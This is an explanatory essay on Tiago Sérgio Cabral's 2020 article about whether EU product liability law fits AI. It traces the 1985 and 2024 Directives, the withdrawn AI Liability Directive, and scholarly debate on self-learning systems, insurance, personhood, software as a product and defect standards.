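# Tiago Sérgio Cabral on whether the EU Product Liability Directive fits artificial intelligence

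## Cabral's article and the law it assesses

"Liability and artificial intelligence in the EU" is a 2020 article by the Portuguese lawyer Tiago Sérgio Cabral in the *Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law*. Its subtitle refers to the adequacy of the "current Product Liability Directive", which was then the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), hereafter the 1985 Directive. That directive set the EU's first common rules on product liability, the branch of law that requires those who make or supply a defective product to compensate the people it injures. Every member state must enact a directive's rules in national law, a step called transposition. After the article appeared, the EU replaced the 1985 Directive with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), hereafter the 2024 Directive, which covers products that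 reach the market after 8 December 2026.

Cabral's profile on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese platform for researchers' CVs, lists the article as published in 2020, in volume 27, issue 5, pages 615 to 635. He was then an associate at the Portuguese law firm Vieira de Almeida, where he worked from 2018 to 2021. He moved to Cuatrecasas, then to Hunton Andrews Kurth in Belgium, and in September 2025 to the European Commission as a legal and policy officer. That month he also completed a doctorate at the University of Minho on the synergies and possible conflicts between the EU's data protection regulation and its 2024 AI Act. His main field is data protection. The 2020 article is the only title on liability in his list of publications, though a 2018 paper on robotics also considers machines that learn for themselves.

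In a two-sentence notice announcing the article, VdA said that Cabral analyses the Directive's shortcomings with regard to AI and possible solutions for adapting EU product liability law to it. So he found the law lacking in some respects, but the firm named neither the shortcomings nor the solutions he preferred. This account is based on the notice, Cabral's other writings, works that cite the article, the legislation and official reports, not on a reading of the article itself.

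### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant was at fault, that the victim suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable care is still liable if its product was defective and hurt someone. In the preamble to the 1985 Directive, the Council defended liability without fault as the only adequate way to share out fairly the risks of modern technological production. The victim must still prove a defect, so the argument in court is about the condition of the product rather than the conduct of the manufacturer.

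The two kinds of claim often exist side by side. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a car accident. The victim typically has a strict claim against the car's owner and a fault claim against the driver, both under national law. If the car was defective, the victim also has a claim against its producer under the 1985 Directive. The owner's insurer usually pays first and can then recover the money from the producer.

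Victims can bring the strict liability claim against producers, but not against people who use products to provide a service. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this limit in 2011, in a case about a hospital bed that had burned a patient during surgery. Member states may still impose strict liability on service providers under their own laws. The limit matters for AI because a hospital, bank or employer often runs a system that another company built. A victim who blames the hospital's use of the system rather than the system itself generally has to sue under national law, which in most cases means proving fault.

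### A claim under the 1985 Directive, step by step

The victim starts by finding someone to sue. The Directive defines "producer" broadly to include the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a component, the producer of a raw material, and any company that puts its own name or trade mark on the product. Anyone who imports the product into the EU for business also counts as a producer. If the producer cannot be identified, each supplier is treated as the producer unless it tells the victim, within a reasonable time, who the producer or its own supplier is. If several of these parties are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and they settle the shares among themselves.

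The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective, roughly, when it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), the Commission's evaluation of the 1985 Directive, describes a case that shows where the difficulty lies. A driver swerved off the road to avoid an obstacle, and his car began to shake violently. The airbag sensors registered an accident. A side airbag went off, struck his neck and compressed an artery, and he had a stroke. His injury was clear, but the courts had to decide whether the producer had correctly calculated the risk that the sensors would malfunction. Two courts rejected the claim, a higher court overturned their decisions, and the parties settled. The case did not involve AI, but a victim of an AI system may well face the same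 sort of dispute about how reliably a device classifies its surroundings before it acts.

The Directive covers only death, personal injury, and damage to property other than the defective product. The property must be of a type ordinarily meant for private use, and the victim must have used it mainly that way. A threshold of 500 ECU, the European currency unit that preceded the euro, keeps small property claims out of court. National law governs compensation for pain and suffering. The Court of Justice has interpreted personal injury fairly broadly, accepting that it includes the cost of an operation to replace a potentially defective pacemaker.

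Even if the victim proves the claim, the producer can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 7. It may show that it never put the product into circulation, that it made the product outside any business activity, or that the defect results from compliance with mandatory public rules. A component maker may show that the defect comes from the design of the larger product or the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Two other defences bear more directly on AI. The later-defect defence applies where the defect probably did not exist when the producer put the product into circulation. The development-risk defence applies where scientific and technical knowledge at that time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. In its 2020 report, the European Commission thought that producers might rely on both more often as products became connected and changeable.

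The victim's own fault can reduce the award or defeat the claim, and the Commission noted that failing to install a safety update might count as fault. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the producer's liability. Under that wording, a producer could not pay the victim less on the ground that a hacker had exploited the defect. The producer also cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

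The victim has three years to bring a claim, starting from the day he or she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Separately, the right to claim expires ten years after the producer put the particular item into circulation, unless the victim has already gone to court.

### From evaluation to replacement

The Commission published its evaluation on 7 May 2018, the first since the Directive took effect. It concluded that the 1985 Directive was still "an adequate tool" but that several of its basic concepts, including product, producer, defect, damage and the burden of proof, needed clarifying. There was very little evidence about AI. An external study had found 798 product liability claims from 2000 to 2016, a figure the Commission thought too low. Only one court case was about emerging digital technology, a data storage unit in Bulgaria. The lack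 of court cases is partly explained by settlements. Respondents to a public consultation estimated that 46% of claims ended in direct negotiation and 32% in court. The legal debate about AI in these years therefore had almost no judgments to draw on, and the Commission declined to draw a definitive conclusion about new technologies. It committed to keeping the principle of strict liability.

The Commission also set up an expert group in two parts. One part, with members from governments, industry, consumer organisations and academia, was to help interpret and perhaps update the Directive. The other, made up of independent academics and practitioners, looked at liability for new technologies as a whole and reported in 2019. According to the Commission's later summary, these experts suggested easing the burden of proof for victims where an operator had broken cybersecurity or other safety rules.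 They also thought that some autonomous devices, such as driverless vehicles and drones in public spaces, posed risks that could justify strict liability for their operation.

The Commission followed with its own report on 19 February 2020, the year of Cabral's article. It found that existing laws could in principle cope with the new technologies, but that the combined effect of AI's characteristics, such as opacity, autonomy and complex supply chains, might leave some victims without compensation they deserved. It therefore proposed to consider "certain adjustments" to the 1985 Directive and to national law. On 28 September 2022, according to the legislative tracker EU Monitor (2022) in *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, the Commission went much further and proposed to replace the Directive altogether. That month it also proposed a companion law on fault claims, the AI Liability Directive.

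Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the replacement directive on 14 December 2023, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the text in January 2024, according to a Council of the European Union (2024) note on the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The Parliament and the Council signed the directive on 23 October 2024. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and gave member states two years to transpose it.

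Under the 2024 Directive, as under the old one, liability is strict, and the victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. The new Directive changes the rules on software, defect, proof and defences, and covers more types of loss and more defendants. Medically recognised psychological harm now counts as injury, and the destruction or corruption of data counts as damage unless the data was used for professional purposes. The Directive also removes the threshold for property damage. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue its authorised representative in the Union or, where there is neither an importer nor a representative, the company that warehouses and ships the product. The three-year and ten-year time limits remain, but a victim whose injury was slow to appear may have up to 25 years.

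In the original text, the new rules applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continued to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Neither covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the first date to 8 December. Because the 1985 Directive continues to govern products already on the market, and claims expire only after ten years, victims could still bring new cases under it until late 2036.

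### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The companion proposal addressed the claims that product liability leaves out. Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, describe its two main measures. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence. Courts would also have presumed a causal link, unless the defendant disproved it, where the defendant had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output and the resulting harm.

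The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it that year. Madeira and colleagues illustrate the remaining gap with a hospital that introduces an AI triage tool without training its staff, testing the tool on local patients or providing a way to escalate doubtful cases. If the tool is not defective as a product, a patient who is harmed must rely on national negligence law, whose rules of evidence differ between member states.

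The European Parliament has since returned to the matter, in a debate on 22 October 2026 that Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. That reply does not really meet the objection, because the AI Act imposes duties meant to prevent harm but, as Madeira and colleagues point out, creates no civil liability regime for harm that happens anyway. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed with Jahangir (2026) both this gap and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when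 several companies build and run one system.

### Transposition and the first review

Most member states were late in preparing for the deadline of 9 December 2026. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from about August, the law firm Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve of the 27 states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm could find no progress in the other five, including Portugal, Cabral's own country. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues named the same three adopters in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated 17 August 2026).

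Germany has since joined them, bringing the total to at least four. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the law's adoption that week. The total may well be higher, since Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to follow in the autumn. Sweden's parliament announced in *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) that it planned to vote on 25 November on a law that would apply only from 1 January 2027. The business blogger Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that no government bill had reached Austria's parliament five days before the deadline. Because the 2024 Directive does not apply directly, a person injured by a new AI product in a late state will at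 first have to rely largely on the old national law.

The Commission must complete its first review of the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2030 and review it again every five years. It should have more information than it had in 2018, because member states must now publish the final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts in cases under the 2024 Directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database.

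## Cabral's reasoning on self-learning machines, and the response to it

Cabral wrote about liability for AI two years before the Maastricht article, while he was a master's student in EU law at the University of Minho. His *Robotics and AI in the European Union* (2018) appeared in *UNIO*, the university's EU law journal, and also covers health care, jobs and European attitudes to robots. He discusses liability for about two pages and concludes by favouring compulsory insurance. He may have changed his mind on any of this by 2020.

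### The foreseeability problem

Consumers need compensation when a robot malfunctions, but a machine that learns from its surroundings may behave in ways its manufacturer could not predict. Cabral calls this the foreseeability problem, a term lawyers already use. A manufacturer must ensure that its product works as intended, and Cabral doubts that this is possible if the product keeps adapting after it is sold. Two robots can leave the factory with identical software and later behave differently because their owners exposed them to different data.

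Cabral's main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Tay imitated a teenage girl and learned from the people who talked to it. Malicious users set out to corrupt it, it began expressing racist views, and Microsoft shut it down. Cabral thinks Tay would probably have been a fun and moderately successful chatbot without their input. He then imagines a robot in every house and expects many owners to give theirs bad data, some through carelessness.

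Tay shows that input can change a machine's behaviour, but it is a less useful example for liability. It was corrupted by strangers, not its owner, and offensive messages are not a kind of damage that the 1985 Directive covers. Microsoft could also probably have foreseen the problem. Nobody could have predicted the particular messages, but it was fairly predictable that some people on a public platform would try to provoke a bot that learned from them. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which advised the Commission independently, relied on a similar distinction in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). In its view, a producer that could predict that unforeseen developments might occur should not escape liability because the particular defect was unforeseeable.

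Another incident in Cabral's paper seems to have involved no learning. A woman in South Korea fell asleep on the floor, and her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. The designers had presumably not planned for an owner lying on the floor. Product liability law has long dealt with ordinary design questions like this.

The new data also does not always come from the user. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024), in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability*, write that updating a generative model with new training data can make it less predictable if that data differs greatly from the original. Training a model on the output of other models can also reinforce existing biases and errors. A developer that chooses the new data has considerable control over what the system learns, so Cabral's sympathy for the manufacturer is less justified in that case. Noto La Diega and Bezerra draw nearly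 the opposite conclusion from Cabral about unpredictability. Because it makes risks harder to assess in advance, they put more weight on compensation after harm occurs and think the risks of AI could justify strict liability.

### Who should bear the loss

Cabral considers the possible defendants in turn. If the manufacturer were liable for everything the robot did, consumers would be well protected, but companies might develop riskier technologies outside the EU. He mentions driverless vehicles, which have to cope with traffic rules, other vehicles and pedestrians who ignore the rules. He gives no figures on companies leaving, and moving development abroad would not help them much, because the 1985 Directive also makes importers liable. A company would have to give up its European sales to keep its product outside the Directive's scope.

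A narrower rule would make manufacturers liable only for data they themselves put into the robot. Companies in a young industry would not have to pay for unpredictable errors or for errors that users caused. But Cabral thinks the rule would also give victims less protection, which might undermine public confidence in the technology, and give manufacturers less reason to invest in failsafe mechanisms.

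The remaining option is to hold the user liable. Cabral distinguishes deliberate tampering from accidentally feeding the robot harmful data, and he thinks liability for accidents would be unfair. Owners would have to be careful whenever they were near the machine, and many people would not buy one. If the manufacturer and the user were both liable, the law would have to settle how their liabilities relate and who has to prove what, which he finds too complex and confusing.

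In his conclusion, Cabral warns legislators against the instinct to protect consumers as much as possible from "potentially evil" robots. Rules that are too strict could overburden European companies and even protect users who caused the damage through malice or negligence. He also argues that liability in medicine should not be so strict that doctors feel bound to follow a machine's diagnosis.

Cabral's concern about careless users conflicts slightly with his wish to spare users who feed in bad data by accident, since accidents often result from carelessness. The 1985 Directive already deals with part of the problem, because a victim's own fault can reduce the award. It is harder to deal with a robot that learns a dangerous habit from its owner and injures a visitor. If the robot was defective, the producer would owe the visitor full compensation, however careless the owner had been.

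The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies did not think unpredictability justified leaving the victim with the loss. In its example, a surgical robot injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, although the hospital was careful and the robot was in good order when it was shipped. If a human surgeon made a comparable mistake, the hospital would be liable under national rules on employers' responsibility for their staff. The experts thought it inconsistent to deny compensation just because the hospital used a machine. This seems a good answer to Cabral's doubt about fairness, since employers cannot fully predict their employees either. But it shifts the loss to the hospital, and Cabral was writing mainly about manufacturers and private users.

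### Mandatory insurance

Cabral prefers mandatory insurance to any of these rules. Legislators could discuss it without waiting for more advanced AI, and it would not overburden manufacturers or users. Manufacturers would still invest in safeguards to lower their premiums. Insurance is also familiar, so it would not scare consumers away. The European Parliament had already raised the idea in a 2017 resolution on robotics.

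Cabral does not say who would buy the policy or what would trigger a payment. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally liable, so lawmakers would still have to make the choice he found so difficult. If manufacturers were liable only for their own data, their insurers would pay nothing to the visitor injured by a robot that had learned from its owner. A scheme could instead pay every victim regardless of liability, but lawmakers would then have to decide who funds it and whether the insurer may recover the money from the person who caused the harm. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made much the same objection, writing that insurance cannot completely replace clear and fair liability rules, partly because insurers rely on those rules to recover what they have paid.

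A manufacturer's incentive to build safer robots depends on how insurers set premiums. Suppose a household robot causes €200 of insured harm on average over its lifetime, and a safeguard costing €50 would reduce this to €120. An insurer that can recognise the safeguard can cut the premium by €80, which leaves the manufacturer €30 better off. If the insurer charges every manufacturer the same premium, the manufacturer spends €50 on the safeguard and saves nothing on the premium.

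Insurers have traditionally estimated risk from past claims, and a new technology has few. The risk of a self-learning system can also change after the insurer has set the premium. The experts expected insurers to use more data logged or streamed from devices, so they thought insurers' access to data would be very important. They also wanted insurance to weaken the duty of care as little as possible.

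The experts were therefore cautious about making insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance suits frequent or severe risks, where the operator probably could not pay the victims itself. EU law already requires it for motor vehicles, airlines and passenger ships. But if no insurer is willing to cover an unfamiliar technology, a duty to insure can effectively keep that technology off the market. Cabral's preferred solution could then have the effect he feared from strict liability. The experts suggested that capping liability or accepting other forms of financial security might help.

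Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with most of this but thought the experts should have taken their argument about the weakness of insurance markets further. Insurance may fail because a risk is too high or too hard to calculate, as the experts had largely acknowledged, or because a product has too few users to share the cost. Bertolini and Episcopo proposed much wider use of compensation funds that pay without proof of fault, perhaps with money from taxes. The experts had recommended funds mainly for harm from unidentified or uninsured technology, with a separate scheme for people seriously injured by cybercrime. A public fund could work well for products such as robotic aids for people with disabilities, which have few users but serve a strong public interest. However, a manufacturer saves nothing by making its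 product safer unless its payments into the fund depend on its risk.

### Legal personhood

Some lawyers have proposed making the machine itself the defendant. The 2017 Parliament resolution asked the Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for robots. Cabral puts the question off, arguing that a robot advanced enough to be liable would probably be advanced enough to have rights, so lawmakers should discuss the two together. In the meantime, he argues, victims need a solution that works for simpler machines.

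The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies rejected personhood for liability purposes on more practical grounds. A victim can't recover damages from a defendant without money, so somebody would have to give a driverless car assets or pay for its insurance. If the assets were too small, victims would seek compensation from the people who benefit from the car. If they were large enough to pay what victims already receive under existing rules, personhood would be a formality.

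Bertolini and Episcopo think this is too sweeping. They agree that machines are objects, but point out that the law treats companies as persons for purely practical reasons and could do the same for certain kinds of AI system. The system would be registered, with minimum capital and possibly insurance. Those who built and ran it would hold shares and bear losses in proportion, and the victim would have one obvious party to sue. On this view, an AI system could be held liable without first being given rights, contrary to what Cabral assumed. But someone still has to supply the capital, and if the capital is small, victims again depend on insurance.

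### A single operator

The experts proposed insuring the liability of the operator, meaning the person who controls the risk of using a technology and benefits from it. A driverless car might have two operators, the owner who chooses the destination and the company that continuously updates the software. Strict liability would fall on whichever had more control. The experts reserved strict liability mainly for machines that move in public spaces and thought smart home appliances would not usually qualify. Bertolini and Episcopo replied that a smart home device could burn down a house and kill the guests. They also objected that adding operator liability to product liability gives the victim of a car crash even more possible defendants to choose from.

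As an alternative, Bertolini (2025) proposes strict liability for high-risk AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, written for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The victim could sue a single operator without proving a defect or fault. The operator could escape liability only in cases of force majeure (extraordinary events beyond its control) or perhaps where the victim had been totally reckless. It could insure itself, recover money from others in the supply chain, and pass the cost on to customers.

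The advantage of a single operator is clearest when nobody can tell what went wrong. Bertolini imagines a man with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm who drives off the road and dies. He may have made a mistake or missed a maintenance appointment, the arm may have misread his nerve signals, or it may have been poorly maintained. Under ordinary rules, his family would have to work out which of these happened before they knew whom to sue. With a single operator, businesses would dispute the cause among themselves later.

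Bertolini and Cabral both rely on insurance to spread the cost, but they disagree about what drives companies away. Cabral fears strict rules, while Bertolini thinks uncertainty does more harm, because companies can insure against liability they can predict. Bertolini also finds no evidence that product liability has made producers invest more in safety, and gives more credit to safety regulation and concern for reputation. If Bertolini is right, Cabral overestimated both the danger of a narrow liability rule and the benefit of lower premiums.

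Bertolini does not keep to a single operator throughout the study. To fit the AI Act, he would also accept liability for the provider, which markets the system under its own name, or the deployer, which uses it professionally, and preferably for both. He expects it to be easy to tell from the facts which of them the victim was dealing with. But if a hospital uses a branded robot, the hospital and the provider might both be exposed to liability, and both might then insure against the same accident. He himself criticises a 2020 Parliament proposal for risking this duplication. He also concedes that the AI Act's test for high-risk systems is uncertain, so a company might not know in advance which liability rule applied to it. The result would favour the private owners Cabral worried about, since a person using a robot at home is not a deployer.

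Bertolini presented the scheme as a rewrite of the proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission has withdrawn that proposal, so any such regime would now need a new one.

### Reception of the 2020 article

Web searches found little response to the Maastricht article. VdA published a notice, and the legal news site The Lawyer ran a short announcement, *Liability and artificial intelligence in the EU*, with the same opening sentence. The searches found no scholarly work that cites the article, but they covered only part of the legal literature, much of which is behind paywalls, so citations may well exist.

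None of the sources found links the article to the 2024 Directive either. The Commission's evaluation and the expert group's report dealt with software, defects and proof before the article appeared, so even a close match between Cabral's suggestions and the new law would not show that he influenced it.

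## Software as a product, and when a learning system is defective

A person hurt by an AI system can claim under strict liability only if the system counts as a product and the court finds it defective. The 1985 Directive left it unclear whether software supplied on its own was a product. The 2024 Directive removes most of that doubt. The harder questions now are where software ends and a service begins, and how safe a system must be when nobody expects it to be perfect.

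### Movables, electricity and code

Article 2 of the 1985 Directive defines a product as any movable, even one built into another movable or into a building, and includes electricity. The original text exempted unprocessed farm produce and game. A 1999 amendment removed that exemption, but neither version mentions software.

The Directive's reference to electricity supports two opposite arguments. If electricity is a product, the drafters evidently did not require products to be tangible, so software may qualify too. Or perhaps they had to name electricity because the definition otherwise excludes intangible things, in which case it excludes software. Comparing language versions doesn't settle the question, because the English word "movables" is broad enough to include software, but the German text uses *Sache*, which the German Civil Code reserves for physical objects.

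Many lawyers read the definition of a product broadly. Navas (2020), in *Producer Liability for AI-Based Technologies in the European Union*, reported a general understanding that standard software could be a product, while a program written to order for one customer looked more like a service. She doubted that this would often matter because, outside health care, she found it hard to see how a standalone program could cause the kinds of damage the Directive covers.

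### One program, supplied in three ways

Suppose a navigation program has a bug that makes it mistake stairs for a ramp. One company builds the program into a delivery robot, which falls down the stairs and breaks a pedestrian's leg. A hobbyist buys the program on a disc and installs it on his own robot. A third robot sends its camera images to the developer's servers, where the same program runs and sends back directions. The second and third robots also fall, and each injures someone.

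Under the 1985 Directive, the claim is strongest when the program came built into the robot. The robot is plainly a movable, the bug makes it unsafe, and its manufacturer is liable. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, described this as the common reading. But they were unsure whether the victim could also sue the developer directly as the maker of a component. They were also unsure about bugs introduced by a later update, because a defendant could argue that the flaw was no longer connected to the physical robot.

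A disc that carries software is also a movable, but the disc itself is not defective. This distinction mattered in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service, the paper was only its medium, and the incorrect advice was not a characteristic of the paper itself. The reader could still pursue other claims, such as one based on fault.

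*Krone* concerned advice to human readers, not code that steers a machine, so it did not decide that software on a disc falls outside the 1985 Directive. But after *Krone* it is very difficult to argue that a faulty program makes a sound disc a defective product, so the victim would have to persuade the court that the program itself is a movable. The developer of the cloud version hands over no object, and what it supplies looks much like a service.

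The same bug could therefore lead to three different results. Koch and colleagues found this hard to justify. A developer that sells software and keeps updating it does much the same job as one that runs the software on its own servers, and users probably expect the same safety from both.

### The new definition

Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product, alongside electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as the files used by 3D printers. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, gives AI systems as an example of software and treats software as a product however it is supplied. All three versions of the navigation program are now products, and the developer is a manufacturer in each case. If the program came built into the robot, the pedestrian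 can sue both the robot's manufacturer and the developer under Article 8(1).

A navigation program also depends on a supply of fresh data. Article 4(3) introduces the "related service", a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. Such a service counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control, and recital 17 gives live traffic data as an example. If the robot rolls into a busy road because its traffic feed has failed, the victim can treat the failure as a defect in the robot. The legislators went further here than Koch and colleagues, who had advised against making manufacturers liable for regular supplies of data such as maps. Internet access is not a related service, but a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection may still be defective.

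The definition still excludes information as such. Recital 13 excludes the content of media files and e-books, as well as mere source code, and so preserves the result in *Krone*. A digital atlas that a driver reads like a book is probably information, while a program that uses the same map to choose a route is software.

### Open-source software

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository does not count as putting it on the market unless the publisher does so in the course of business. If the robot's manufacturer took its stair-detection module from a volunteer project, the volunteers would owe the pedestrian nothing, but the manufacturer would be liable for the module's flaws as if it had written the code itself.

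Software under a free licence qualifies for the exemption only if its supply is not commercial. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or takes personal data in return and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Article 4(7) also covers products that a business gives away. A company that publishes a free AI model to attract customers to its paid services may well fall outside the exemption, although the recitals do not cover that case.

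### The case against covering all software

In *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper for the think tank ECIPE, Bauer and Sisto opposed the extension while the 2022 proposal was still under negotiation. They argued that a standalone program cannot physically act on anybody, that bugs are normal in software and developers can fix them remotely, and that developers often cannot control what others build with their code. They wanted to limit strict liability to critical applications capable of serious harm and leave the rest to contract law and fault-based liability. They also worried about insurance. The Commission roughly estimated that covering standalone software, compensating more kinds of damage and easing the burden of proof would together raise companies' liability premiums by 25% on average.

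Some of these concerns are less serious than they sound. Bauer and Sisto thought insurers would struggle to assess programs such as word processors and payroll software, but these will rarely injure anyone, and the Directive does not cover purely financial loss. Contract law does not help a pedestrian injured by a robot that someone else bought. Bauer and Sisto also found that legal uncertainty reduces output in technology-heavy industries, but their indices covered many kinds of legal risk, so the result is weak evidence of this particular law's effect.

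Their point about control over other people's products is stronger. The developer of a general-purpose vision module may not know that a customer will put it in a delivery robot. The legislators made a small concession in Article 12(2), which lets a small software company and the manufacturer that uses its code agree that the manufacturer will not seek reimbursement from the company for compensation paid to victims. Victims can still sue the software company directly.

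Another argument for holding producers liable is that they have more control over the product. A passenger in a driverless car chooses neither its speed nor its path, while the manufacturer designed the system and can usually still change it. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, applies this argument to systems that learn. The error may come from outdated data, a bad choice by the algorithm or a function that the product has newly learned, but in each case the manufacturer or the AI provider can correct it. He therefore thinks liability should be concentrated on the manufacturer. This is a reason to doubt the operator liability that Bertolini proposes, at least where the operator is a taxi company that can do little about a software fault except take its cars off the road. Under Bertolini's proposal, however, the operator could try to recover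 what it paid from the manufacturer.

### Chatbots and social media

Under the 2024 Directive, software supplied as a service is a product but a genuine service is not, and it is not obvious which a chatbot is. The question is becoming practical. Parents have sued OpenAI in San Francisco, claiming that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide, and a Los Angeles jury has found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms. In the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a group of law professors expects similar claims in Europe and considers how they might fit the Directive.

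The Institute mainly suggests asking who uses the software. A person who drives her own car uses a product, while a person who takes a taxi receives a service from a company that uses one. For software, the Institute would look at who chose the program over other means, who decides when to run it, who enters the input and who first checks the output. On this approach, a companion chatbot is clearly a product, because the person who confides in it does all of these things. So is an app that examines a patient's photographs of her own skin. A hospital that uses AI to read her scans provides a service, but the company that developed the AI is still the manufacturer of a product.

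A provider of a genuine service may still be liable as the manufacturer of software that it developed for its own use, such as a social media company that wrote its own moderation algorithm. The Institute bases this on *Veedfald*, a 2001 judgment about a defective fluid that a healthcare provider had made for use in its own hospitals. It concedes that the Court of Justice may refuse to extend the case to software that is closely interwoven with a service. Victims could also argue that the service is a component of the app people use to reach it, but the Institute accepts that the Court may find this far-fetched.

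The Institute returns to *Krone* and changes its facts. If a platform merely displays a user's post with the wrong treatment time for a horseradish poultice, the post is information and the platform is not liable for it as a product. The result changes if the platform's AI composes the faulty recipe from several sources, or if the algorithm has wrongly learned to pick the longest treatment time from many correct and incorrect posts. In both cases, the software's own functioning has caused the injury.

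Izquierdo Grau considers chatbots more contentious. He points to the exclusion of information and notes that a phone's maker would not be liable for a chatbot's medical advice. That is surely right about the phone's maker, but it does not settle whether the company that supplies the chatbot would be liable. The Institute's distinction between displaying and generating text seems more convincing, since the legislators expressly named AI systems as software. It will not resolve every case, because a chatbot that finds a faulty recipe online and repeats it word for word would fall somewhere between the Institute's examples. The Institute calls its view tentative, pending a ruling by the Court of Justice.

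### How safe is safe enough?

Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, the safety that a person is entitled to expect depends on all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. Article 7 of the 2024 Directive keeps this test and adds the safety that EU or national law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the particular victim hoped for, and manufacturers cannot lower it simply by listing every possible danger in the manual.

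A court can judge whether an exploding bottle was defective by comparing it with the millions that did not explode. Copies of a program normally share the same flaws, so the court has to judge the design. According to the European Law Institute, it does not need to read the code because it can look at how the software behaves. But some software errors are practically unavoidable, and people are not entitled to expect absolute safety, so a single mistake does little to prove that a program is defective.

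Suppose a skin-cancer app misses 10 of 100 melanomas where dermatologists would miss 15, but almost any dermatologist would have caught four of those 10. Izquierdo Grau cites a proposal to ask whether a learning system substantially reduces the risk compared with a human doing the same task. The app might well pass this test, even though the patients with those four melanomas would have been better off seeing a doctor.

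For design defects, Navas prefers to ask whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative, and she would make the manufacturer prove that it did not. If a modest change in the training data would have let the app detect those four cases, the app is defective under her test even though it outperforms doctors overall. The patient could not rely solely on a rival app that misses only six, because under Article 7(3) the existence of a better product does not in itself establish a defect. Navas accepts that her test amounts to liability for fault. The European Law Institute notes that it remains disputed whether courts may weigh risks against benefits in this way. An overall comparison with doctors can hardly be the whole test, though, since people who rely on an app may reasonably expect it to detect what any doctor would see.

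### Products that change after sale

The 1985 test applies as of the moment when the producer put the product into circulation. This makes it hard to apply to a household robot that was safe then but learned six months later to push past people on the stairs. Navas suggested treating each update as a product with its own moment of circulation. She thought an unpredictable decision that the system had taught itself could be a design defect if the designers had made no allowance for unpredictability.

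Article 7(2)(c) of the 2024 Directive expressly requires courts to consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council add that manufacturers who build a product that can start acting in unexpected ways should still answer for the resulting harm. This largely rejects unforeseeability as a reason to spare manufacturers from liability.

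Under Article 7, learning is only one of several circumstances considered in deciding whether a product is defective. Read literally, the recital would make any harmful habit the robot learned sufficient for liability, but a recital cannot override an article. A visitor whom the robot knocks over therefore presumably still has to show that it was less safe than the public may expect. The European Law Institute likewise says only that a hazardous ability to learn could be a defect.

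Izquierdo Grau would apply this criterion only to generative AI, which he describes as AI that keeps learning from its environment. This seems to be a mistake. Article 7 does not mention generative AI, and many generative models do not learn during use and change only when their developer updates them. Some non-generative systems do keep learning, such as a heating controller that adapts to a household's habits.

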